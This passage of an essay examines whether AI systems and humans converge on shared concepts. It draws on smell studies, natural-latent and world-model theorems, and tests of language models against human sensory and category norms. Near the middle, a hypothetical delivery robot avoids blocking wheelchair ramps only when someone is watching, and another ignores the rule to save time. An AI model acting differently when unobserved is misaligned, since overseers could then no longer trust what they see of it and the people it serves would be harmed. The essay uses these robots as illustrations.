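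Culture may matter somewhat more for other aspects of smell. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* (2025) covers 909 people from 16 regions, who judged smells on 12 qualities, including intensity and edibility. Region explained 8 to 10 per cent of the variation and affected judgements of intensity more than those of pleasantness.

The 41 per cent measures how much the choice of molecule matters to human receptors and brains. An analysis of variance can attribute variation only to factors that vary, and everyone in the study smelled the substances with a human nose. The figure is therefore not the share that comes from the world independently of the observer.

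Suppose the researchers had added an equal number of dung flies, and the flies ranked the ten substances in the reverse order. A substance with an average rank of 2 among people would have an average rank of 9 among flies, which makes 5.5 overall. Every other substance would also average 5.5, so the molecule by itself would explain none of the variation. The whole 41 per cent would move to the interaction between molecule and species, even though the chemistry and the human rankings had not changed.

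Real species don't differ this neatly. Arshamian and colleagues note that a wide range of species share preferences among smells, possibly because of processes in the receptors. Their study doesn't settle whether people are born with these preferences or learn them from experiences common to all societies. Needs could also be involved. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (2026) gives an evolutionary reason to expect the most agreement about bad smells, which can come from rotten food or animal waste and signal a risk of infection. A machine that can't catch a disease doesn't have this reason to avoid them.

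Arshamian and colleagues also used a computer model to predict the rankings from several thousand chemical features of each molecule. Its predictions matched a person's rankings at least as well as the rankings of another person from the same culture did. Measuring these features doesn't require a sense of smell, but the model learned which of them make a smell pleasant from New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other substances.

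## What does theory predict for learners with different sensors and goals?

Theorems, unlike surveys of people, can cover learners that nobody has built or met. A few give conditions under which two learners must share a concept, or under which an agent must have learned how its environment works. They support convergence most clearly for learners that share some observations and whose goals depend on the same features of the world.

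### The natural latent theorem

Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with a *latent*, a variable that the learner infers instead of observing directly. For example, the two parts could be well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container, and Alice's latent could be the temperature. Bob may use a completely different latent, provided that the two learners meet two conditions:

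- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Mediation: each learner's latent accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. Once Alice knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give her no further information about those in the other.

Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses. She has that guarantee exactly when her latent also meets a third condition:

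- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to work out the latent. Alice can find the temperature from either chunk.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can calculate the temperature from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. By mediation, the two parts are independent once we know the value of Bob's latent, so Alice's two answers are then independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one temperature, so his latent determines hers.

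Conversely, Alice has no such guarantee without redundancy. Bob could use a complete description of the first chunk as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows everything about the first chunk can't learn more about it from the second. If Bob's latent determines Alice's even then, the first chunk alone must be enough to work hers out. The same argument applies to the second chunk.

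If Bob's latent is natural as well, each latent determines the other, and the two learners have the same concept in different notation.

A real chunk of gas gives only an estimate of the temperature, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of their theorem that allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice wants to know whether the first batch came up mostly heads. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer as the first, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer, where one bit is complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. The theorem then guarantees that knowing Bob's latent leaves no more than about 0.12 bits.

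Natural latents don't always exist. People's heights and weights are related, but no quantity that explains the relation can easily be worked out both from height alone and from weight alone. Whether a natural latent exists also depends on how the learners divide up the world. One roll of a loaded die reveals little about how it is loaded, whereas 500 rolls give a good estimate. The loading is therefore close to a natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, but not between two single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some suitable division.

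### Three bits and two sensors

Learners with different sensors may not satisfy the first condition, agreement on observables. Suppose boxes pass through a warehouse twice a day. Each box is heavy or light, red or green, and magnetic or non-magnetic. These three properties are independent and don't change during the day, and each value is equally likely. One robot has a scale and a camera, while another has a scale and a magnetometer.

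Each robot has a natural latent over its own observations. The first robot's natural latent is weight and colour together, because its morning and evening readings each reveal both, and nothing else links them. The second robot's is weight and magnetism together. But the robots share only the readings from their scales, so the theorem guarantees a translation only for weight. The second robot's readings contain no information about colour, so nobody could use them to guess a box's colour correctly more than half the time, however many boxes the robot had handled.

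The result is different if colour and magnetism tend to go together. The table shows what happens if red boxes are usually magnetic and green ones usually aren't.

| Boxes that fit the pattern | Best possible guess at colour from the second robot's readings | Information about colour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% correct | 0 bits |
| 75% | 75% correct | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 90% correct | 0.53 bits |
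| 100% | 100% correct | 1 bit |

In the last row, the second robot's magnetic boxes are the same boxes as the first robot's red ones, so their categories match despite their different sensors. Birds are closer to this case because their features tend to occur together, while metamers, different lights that look identical to people, are closer to the first row.

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis reply that capable learners aren't limited to the senses they start with. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) discussed this with Wentworth and gave the example of a thermal camera, which lets people track infrared light they can't see. A commenter later pointed out that people inferred that something carries a tree species' inherited traits long before anyone could read its DNA. So a learner can have good evidence that a variable exists without being able to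 measure its value.

This reply works for any property that affects something the learner can detect. If magnetic boxes stuck to steel shelves, the first robot could discover magnetism from the way they moved. But if colour affected nothing that the second robot could detect, the robot could not discover it, however intelligent it was. One defender of the hypothesis also accepted that the more two learners' sensors differ, the more capable the learners have to be before their concepts converge. We should therefore expect weaker systems with different sensors to form different concepts.

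### What the guarantee leaves out

In the second half of the proof, Bob used a complete description of the first chunk of gas. This version of Bob satisfies the theorem, because anyone who knows how fast every molecule is moving can calculate the temperature. But Bob may never do the calculation, and with a complete description he has no need for a concept of temperature.

The guarantee therefore covers what someone could calculate from Bob's latent, not whether Bob represents the temperature simply or uses it. The calculation might be easy, as it is for an average, or too difficult for anyone ever to carry out. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and they add that the two learners would still have to discover which words refer to which latents.

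A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between the parts, since any other variable that does so must contain at least the same information. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that a system that predicts one part from another but can pass on only a little information will therefore tend to represent the natural latent. This is plausible for a learner with limited capacity, but less so for one with memory to spare.

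Mediation is also a demanding condition to place on Bob. A learner has reason to explain the dependence between two chunks of gas only if it has to predict one from the other or has some other use for the relation. A valve that releases gas when the pressure beside it gets too high needs no model of the rest of the container. So whether the theorem applies to a learner depends partly on the learner's goals.

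### Agents with many goals

An agent's success can sometimes show what it must have learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep making good decisions when their circumstances change. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar combination of treatments. The doctor must judge which patients are at greatest risk without first making random decisions to see what happens. To do this well after every such change, the doctor needs to know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

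Richens and Everitt proved that, except in some finely balanced cases, the decisions of such an agent contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The reconstruction becomes exact as the decisions become optimal. It can include causal relations between variables that the agent doesn't observe. But it covers only the variables that influence what the agent is trying to achieve, so the doctor's decisions need not contain any information about the colour of the walls. The proof also assumes that the agent decides well under a very wide range of changes, and that its decisions don't alter the relevant part of the environment.

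*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals rather than the environment, and shows how to recover an agent's knowledge by offering it a series of either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a sticky button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. Before pressing it ten times, an agent must commit to the door opening either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The best choice is "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or less, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7 or more. An observer who sees the agent's choice switch at 7 can infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With 100 presses, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

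Their general result puts a limit on the error in each recovered probability:

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row. The agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1, the largest possible error falls from 0.23 for ten sub-goals to 0.07 for a hundred. The researchers also tested a similar method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

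An agent that only has to produce an immediate outcome doesn't need a model of its environment, because it never has to plan beyond its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, no useful limits on the environment's transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

These results don't settle which concepts an agent will have. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, so two agents in the same environment start with the same information. An agent could also know how each arrangement of molecules leads to the next without grouping any of them as "hot" or "cold". The proof also shows only that an agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

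In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extended the approach to agents that observe only part of their environment. An agent that does well on average must remember enough to make the distinctions that its tasks test, but it can ignore others. Nayebi also proved that if two agents are nearly perfect at the same tasks and have no unnecessary memory, they must make the same distinctions, although they may encode them differently. Because real general agents are better at some tasks than others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees only for the parts of the environment that an agent handles well.

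### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar. They called this the contravariance principle.

In the warehouse example, three yes-or-no properties give eight kinds of box, which can be divided into categories in 4,140 ways. A division is good enough for a robot if it never puts two boxes that the robot has to treat differently in the same category.

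| Properties the robot must act on | Divisions that are good enough | Fewest categories needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,140 | 1 |
| Weight | 225 | 2 |
| Weight and colour | 16 | 4 |
| Weight, colour and magnetism | 1 | 8 |

Two robots that have to act on all three properties must therefore divide the boxes in the same way. But a robot that only has to put heavy boxes on the bottom shelf can ignore colour and magnetism, and one that only has to separate red boxes from green ones can ignore weight. If these last two robots use as few categories as possible, each will have two, and knowing how one robot categorises a box will give no information about how the other does.

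In the last row, however, the robots agree only because they must treat every kind of box separately. Hard tasks give learners a reason to notice the same differences, but much less reason to ignore the same ones. The category "chair", for example, groups objects that differ in colour, material and style. To explain why two learners would both form it, we also need some limit on memory or communication, as with the basic level.

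*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the principle into theorems about neural networks. It measured a task's difficulty by the number of units the task forces a layer of the network to use. Suppose two networks each have 100 units in a layer, and the task requires at least 80 of them. If weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the other's at this layer and the next, then at least 80 of the units in this layer must match individually. A second set of theorems assumes this weighted-sum match only at the final layer and shows that the earlier layers must then match too.

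Yamins and Nayebi conclude that some convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. Their theorems support this for networks of similar design that have no unnecessary units and solve the same hard task from the same inputs. The theorems don't cover a person and a machine with different sensors and objectives, whose tasks could both be hard but different. Even for models trained for similar tasks, *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) claims only that researchers can sometimes find convergence.

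### Does the observer decide what is natural?

Soto suggested to Wentworth that natural abstractions depend on an observer's goals. People find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns in a gas, but someone who cared only about the position of one molecule might have no use for it. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary for predicting where that molecule will be much later. Collisions quickly magnify any measurement error, so ordinary measurements can't support a better prediction.

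Soto answered that the summary then depends on what an observer can measure, so an observer with different sensors might need a different summary. Wentworth agreed. The case for gas pressure as a natural abstraction therefore holds for a wide range of goals, but only for observers whose measurements have limited precision.

Another critic of the hypothesis illustrated the role of goals with a game on a six-by-six board of pixels. One player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other earns points for making the outer rim white and the central four-by-four square black. Both see the whole board and have to keep their programs short. The critic expected the first player to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to form "rim" and "centre". Half of the rim and half of the centre lie in the top half, so knowing a pixel's category for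 one player doesn't help to predict its category for the other.

The critic concluded that restricting the hypothesis to learners with similar sensors, environments, limits and goals would protect it from such examples but make it almost trivial.

Defenders replied that narrow goals are a poor test. In his conversation with Soto, Wentworth described a game in which the players don't learn how to win until late in the game. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information that would help under many possible rules. Such an agent has reason to track many abstractions and pick up new ones when it needs them. Two such agents should share more concepts than two specialists, even if their final goals differ. Another commenter noted that if both players used the same pixel board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would learn the other's categories.

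General goals wouldn't lead to any particular abstraction on the pixel board. A player that had to be ready for any scoring region would need to track all 36 pixels separately. The board starts in a random pattern, so no pixel helps to predict another and there is nothing for a natural category to summarise. In a gas, by contrast, collisions make most details about the molecules useless for prediction, whatever the observer wants to know. The game shows that goals can determine a learner's categories when the environment has no structure, so it is weak evidence about environments that have structure.

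Soto accepted that broad goals and better instruments might leave only small differences between observers, but wanted quantitative arguments for this. Large differences would matter for AI alignment. A system that developed an unexpected goal involving molecular detail could form concepts to suit that goal, and researchers who relied on recognising familiar concepts might not understand the new ones.

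A commenter objected that the world limits which abstractions are useful. Nearly any learner that modelled gases would arrive at pressure. Almost none would benefit from tracking the central point of the United States, defined as the point with half the population on each side. Soto replied that some possible world could favour two very different sets of concepts, and that we can only find out whether ours does by examining it in detail.

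## How much of the agreement between AI systems and people is inherited?

Existing AI systems agree with people about many categories, but nearly all the most capable ones learned from things that people made. Agreement that results from training on human products is *inherited agreement*. A machine can inherit even categories that depend on human bodies. A large language model, which learns mainly by predicting the next word in human writing, has no fingers, but it counts in tens because most of the people whose writing it learned from do.

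### How human biology reaches a machine

People write much more about what they can see, eat, lift and fear than about things their senses miss, such as the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to a flower. Labels and captions add to this human influence on training data, and may be why vision-language models share people's preference for basic names such as "dog".

Photographs without captions also reflect human choices. People choose what to photograph, stand at a convenient height and make the subject fill enough of the frame. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a fairly general network trained on raw photographs will learn the concept of an apple. But someone first had to decide that the apple was worth photographing. A camera left on the ground in an orchard to take a picture every minute would record mostly grass. A network might still learn about apples from those pictures,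 but it would have to do so without a photographer picking them out.

Most digital cameras put a red, green or blue filter over each point on the sensor. They usually have two green filters for every red and blue one, because human eyes get most of their fine detail from the green part of the spectrum. Designers also adjust the output to look right to eyes with three types of cone. A camera that matched human color vision perfectly would record the same values for any two lights that look identical to people, and a network trained on its pictures could not learn to tell those lights apart.

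Compression removes more information. JPEG describes each pixel by one brightness value and two colour values. It commonly keeps the brightness of every pixel but stores the colour values only once for each block of four, so 12 numbers become six. People hardly notice, because they see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour. But compression might remove the tiny coloured spots that a machine needs to identify beetles, before its training even begins. Similarly, MP3 discards sounds that a human listener wouldn't hear because of louder sounds at nearby pitches.

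Many systems for recognising speech and other sounds also convert frequency to the mel scale, which researchers derived from listeners' judgements of equal steps in pitch. A common formula is

*m* = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + *f*/700),

where *f* is the frequency in hertz and *m* the pitch in mels. Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, while going from 8,000 to 8,100 hertz covers only 13. If a system divides the mel scale into equal bands, it therefore represents the low sounds in about ten times as much detail. Speech recordings often contain 16,000 samples per second, which can't capture anything above 8,000 hertz and so leaves out most of the calls that bats use to navigate.

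Finally, developers train many language models on human preferences, rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, note that the raters may draw on knowledge outside language. For example, a rater who has smelled rotten fish can correct a model that has only read about the smell. Xu and colleagues think this had little effect on their own results, because training penalises a model for moving far from its earlier version, but they couldn't check because the companies don't publish the details of this training.

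The camera and the file format limit which distinctions a network can make. Text, captions and human preferences also push it towards particular human categories.

### Why the inference changes direction

The usual argument is that people agree on concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world, so other minds should have them too. For a language model, that prediction can be right even if the concepts don't reflect the world's structure.

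In the earlier illustration, human agreement left a researcher with a probability of 0.58 that the world supplies some category, and 0.57 that an AI system without human data would form it. Suppose a language model acquires a category that people everywhere write about with probability 0.95 if the world supplies it and 0.90 if it doesn't. The researcher should then expect the model to have the category with probability

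0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.90 ≈ 0.93.

When a language model has a category that all people share, the probability that the world supplies the category rises only from 0.58 to 0.59. The same result from a system without human data would raise it to 0.96. Human universals can therefore predict a language model's concepts very well, but the success of those predictions is almost no evidence about the concepts of a learner that never had human data.

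### What language models know about the senses

Xu and colleagues tested how much of a human concept a model can recover without a body. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate thousands of English words, and compared their ratings with those from two large surveys of people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven were non-sensory, including how pleasant, exciting, large or concrete the thing a word names is. Six concerned the senses, including touch, smell and sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body. The non-sensory dimensions had ratings for 5,553 words, and the others had ratings for 4,442.

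On most of the non-sensory dimensions, the models' ratings had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the average human ratings. (A correlation of 1 means the words fall in the same order in both sets of ratings, and 0 means no relation.) GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for pleasantness. On two of the bodily dimensions where it did well, touch and actions with the hands and arms, its correlations were 0.76 and 0.66.

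Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model resembled the person less closely than another person did.

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

This test favors the model, because part of the difference between two people's ratings is noise. A model that always gave the average human rating would agree with most people more closely than they agree with one another.

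The decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features was less regular when the researchers compared how models and people arranged the words by overall similarity. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but pasta is more like noodles across all the senses. In OpenAI's models, the similarity to human arrangements was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. In Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The evidence is therefore more consistent for a motor gap than for a sensory one.

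A lack of bodily experience could explain the motor gap, but so could the training text. As Xu and colleagues note, people describe their movements less often. Few recipes explain how to move one's wrist while stirring, because readers already know how to stir.

Images seemed to help with the dimensions most closely related to vision. Across the 18 dimensions, how closely a dimension relates to vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The benefit may extend to touch, because people's ratings for touch and vision are related. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than their use of images, and OpenAI publishes little about how it trains them, so we can't be sure that the images caused the improvement.

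Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see language models as a powerful tool for separating the contributions of language and the senses to human concepts. It is reasonable to use them to separate language from a person's own sensory experience, but people with all the usual senses wrote the training text. A text-only model that rates roses as strong-smelling learned this indirectly from people who had smelled them. The study therefore measures how much sensory experience people put into words, rather than what a learner could discover without anyone's senses.

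Developers can also pass on this knowledge directly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training models further on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved their own ratings. Those models would agree better with people without having touched or smelled anything.

### Categories inside the models

A model's answers can differ from the way it represents words internally. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 40 models represent 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The items came from 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how typical each item was of its category.

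The researchers sorted each model's representations into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well the two groupings matched using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Each model's best-matching layer typically scored about 0.55, so the models recovered much of the human grouping but far from all of it.

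Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million adjustable parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of some models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, even older methods that learn from which words occur near one another, did about as well as many modern models. Fairly simple patterns of human word use therefore contain the boundary between birds and furniture, and a system can learn it without encountering any birds or chairs. Inheritance is thus enough to explain much of the agreement between these systems and people.

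The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether models represented "robin" as closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation with human typicality was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. But the distance between two words is a crude measure of what a model has learned about birds, and a model might still rank birds by typicality correctly if prompted.

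Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress information more aggressively than people. They scored each way of grouping the items by

*L* = complexity + *β* × distortion,

with *β* set to 1. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group. Groupings from the models had lower scores than the human categories, which Shani and colleagues interpret as more efficient compression at the cost of richer meaning.

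This comparison favours the models. The formula needs a position for every item, and these come from the models because the human data contain only categories and ratings. The sorting method also chooses groups that keep distortion low. Suppose a model places four items at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line. Pairing the neighbours gives a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.25, so *L* is 1.25. If people instead pair the first item with the third and the second with the fourth, the complexity is the same but the distortion is 6.25, so *L* is 7.25. People would get the worse score even if they considered the paired items similar. The result is good evidence that people and models group items differently, but weak evidence that people compress less.

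In a partial replication, *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found the same weakness in typicality. To look for a closer match to human concepts, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into a small number of active features that researchers can often interpret. These features recovered category boundaries no better than the original representations, and their correlations with human typicality were close to zero for most categories. Adding an adjective, as in "yellow shovel", could also switch off features that had been active for "shovel", even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems.

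Larger models seem to get closer to people in some respects. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3, with human ratings on ten dimensions of meaning. Model size explained about 16 per cent of the variation in similarity to people. The models separated animacy (whether something is alive) most clearly from the other dimensions, while people separated space most clearly.

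### Predicting people and using their concepts

When Xu and colleagues asked GPT models how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, the models kept answering that they had no biological body. The researchers therefore asked instead how strongly "human beings" experience it. A model can answer this well by predicting what people would say, whether or not it sorts the world as they do. Similarly, a dog owner knows which foods, such as chocolate, are poisonous to dogs, but she doesn't use that category to choose her own food.

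*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared a task that names the human dimensions with one that leaves the model to choose. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first task, the models rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 dimensions such as emotion, colour and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

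In the second task, the models freely listed properties for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the properties into types and compared how often people and models produced each type for each word. The best correlation was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. The models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. The original words were German and the models received English translations, which could have reduced the match, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave a similar result (0.33 against 0.91).

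A model can contain information about which words people connect with emotion without mentioning emotion when it describes those words. That information can still affect the model's behaviour. Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in some models that tracked human dimensions, and strengthening these features made the models produce more properties of the corresponding kind.

The same distinction matters for the concept "good". One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* guessed that different kinds of agents won't reliably form the human concept, but allowed that it might be natural for an agent that has to predict its observations of humans. These views are compatible, because any system that deals with people could benefit from knowing that they praise honesty and punish theft, just as it could benefit from knowing what they eat.

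Another commenter attributed moral instincts to our evolution as intelligent social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If this is right, human cultures could share a concept of goodness that intelligent creatures living like ants would lack. Someone objected that instincts differ from concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet they understand both ideas. This is a good objection to the claim that an agent must have human instincts to understand human morality, but it doesn't show that an agent without those instincts would have any reason to act on the concept.

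The post mentions that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, has led some people to believe that training can find a general and possibly natural concept of good, but it leaves open whether they are right. The model learned from a huge amount of human writing about right and wrong, and its developers also trained it towards behaviour they approved of. Its concept of good could therefore be human in origin, even if the model uses it sincerely and consistently.

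Suppose three delivery robots can all correctly say that people think it is bad to block a wheelchair ramp. The first parks on ramps whenever that saves time, so it has a model of the human category but doesn't use it to plan. The second avoids ramps only when someone is watching, so it uses the category to predict complaints. The third avoids ramps even when nobody could find out, so the category affects its choices more directly, though human training may still be the reason. Asking the robots what people consider good wouldn't reveal these differences.

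### Can overlap in training data be ruled out?

Researchers sometimes compare AI systems with one another instead of with people, but agreement between the systems could also be inherited if they learned from the same websites. In experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues, models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people, so counting each model as an independent observation would exaggerate the evidence.

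*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 44 models, 25 that process images and 19 that process text. Each model represents a concept as a point in its own space. The researchers rotated the spaces to line them up as well as possible and then compared directions between concepts, such as the direction from "cat" to "dog". A score of 1 means the direction is the same in both models, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. The average score was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model.

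Shang and colleagues acknowledge that complete independence of training data is unattainable for models of this kind. Most of the language models learned from overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and many of the vision models learned from overlapping collections of pictures and captions. They offer three reasons to think that the overlap isn't the whole explanation:

- Untrained networks of the same design had scores near zero, so the similarity must come from training.
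- Vision and language models agreed although one kind learned from pictures and the other from text.
- Models with substantially different training collections still agreed to some extent. On individual pictures, a vision model trained on the ImageNet collection scored 0.38 with one trained on pictures and captions from the web.

The comparison between vision and language is the most useful of these. DINO, a vision model trained without captions, scored 0.306 when compared with the language model Llama on individual pictures and their captions. CLIP, which is trained on captions, scored 0.311. Direct training on captions therefore can't explain much of the match between vision and language.

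Even DINO learned from pictures that people had chosen to take, in a format made for human eyes. The comparison of concepts also relied on human categories, because the researchers used classes from ImageNet, in which people had sorted pictures under nouns. They represented each class by the average of its members, which removes accidental details such as the background but keeps the groupings people had made. The models might agree less about groupings that no human language has a word for.

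The controls therefore make it unlikely that the models agree only because they saw the same documents, but don't rule out that the models agree because all their data came from the same species. Shang and colleagues say that separating shared training data from shared world structure "remains an open question". They also leave open whether the directions the models share match the way people organise concepts.

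## What happens when architecture, objective and training data are varied?

AI systems trained on similar data often also have similar architectures (the network's design, fixed before training) and objectives (the quantity a network is trained to improve), and any of the three could explain why the systems agree. Researchers can vary each one deliberately, which nobody can do with human eyes or needs.

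### A crossed experiment

Ideally, an experimenter would train networks with every combination of these factors and show them all the same test items. Suppose there are two architectures and two collections of photographs, one of wildlife and one of household scenes. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, while a transformer compares patches from all over the picture with one another. Each network scores four pairs of things from 0 (nothing alike) to 10 (identical). The scores are invented:

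| Pair | Convolutional, wildlife | Convolutional, household | Transformer, wildlife | Transformer, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf and dog | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| dog and cat | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| cat and cushion | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| dog and car | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The scores have a variance of 8, which divides exactly into three parts:

- Differences between the pairs account for 5 (62.5 per cent). Their averages are 8, 6, 4 and 2.
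- Differences between the architectures account for 1 (12.5 per cent). The transformers give every pair two points more.
- The interaction between pairs and training data accounts for 2 (25 per cent). Household photographs make a cat less like a dog and more like a cushion.

The main effect of architecture here raises or lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't change which things are grouped together. The interaction does change the grouping, as some networks group a cat with a dog and others group it with a cushion.

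The 62.5 per cent reflects whatever all the learners have in common as well as the structure of the world. If the experimenter had used only wildlife photographs, differences between the pairs would have accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, even though the animals were the same. In the study of smells, the human nose similarly added to the variance attributed to differences between the items.

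Training many networks from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually collect existing ones and compare groups that differ mainly in one respect. These comparisons are less conclusive than a crossed experiment because the factors tend to change together. For example, a network trained on captions may also have been trained on many more pictures.

### Measuring similarity between networks

Researchers usually compare the networks' representations, the internal patterns of activity that encode each input. One network may encode a picture with 384 numbers and another with 2,048, so researchers can't compare the representations number by number. Instead, they show both networks the same items and calculate a similarity matrix for each network, a table of how similar its representations are for every pair of items. The two tables are the same size regardless of the networks' internal structure.

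Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, reduces the comparison to one number:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

*X* and *Y* contain the two networks' activity, with one row per item and each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means both networks arrange the items the same way, apart from a rotation or a uniform change of scale.

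A second measure uses only each item's nearest neighbours. If four of the ten pictures closest to a robin in one network are also among the ten closest in the other, the robin scores 0.4. The final score is the average over all items.

Both scores need to be compared with what unrelated networks would get. With 1,024 items, two random lists of ten neighbours share about 1 per cent of their entries. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level for CKA can be far higher. It rises with the width of the networks relative to the number of items. For two unrelated sets of *d* random features measured on *n* items, it is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). That is 0.09 when there are ten times as many items as features, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many features as items. With so many features, each item is similar to itself and about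 equally dissimilar to all the others, so the two similarity matrices look much the same. Real features overlap, which usually makes the problem less severe.

Deeper networks also have more opportunities to match by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score, and two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare.

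To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one network, so that its robin might be paired with the other network's teapot. They repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, for many such shuffles. The score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.17.

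### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different data, objectives and even types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models, which saw only pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which read only the captions. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models about which items were neighbours, but the score reached only 0.16. With ten neighbours per item, that is an average of 1.6 in common, far more than two random lists would share. They leave open whether the remaining disagreement is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

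Huh and colleagues explain convergence partly by the contravariance principle, under which harder tasks have fewer solutions. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best solution and that training favours simple solutions. They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised world where every observation identifies the event behind it. Real senses, including human colour vision, don't meet this condition, and Huh and colleagues accept that missing information could limit how far two learners converge. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions improved the match with the pictures.

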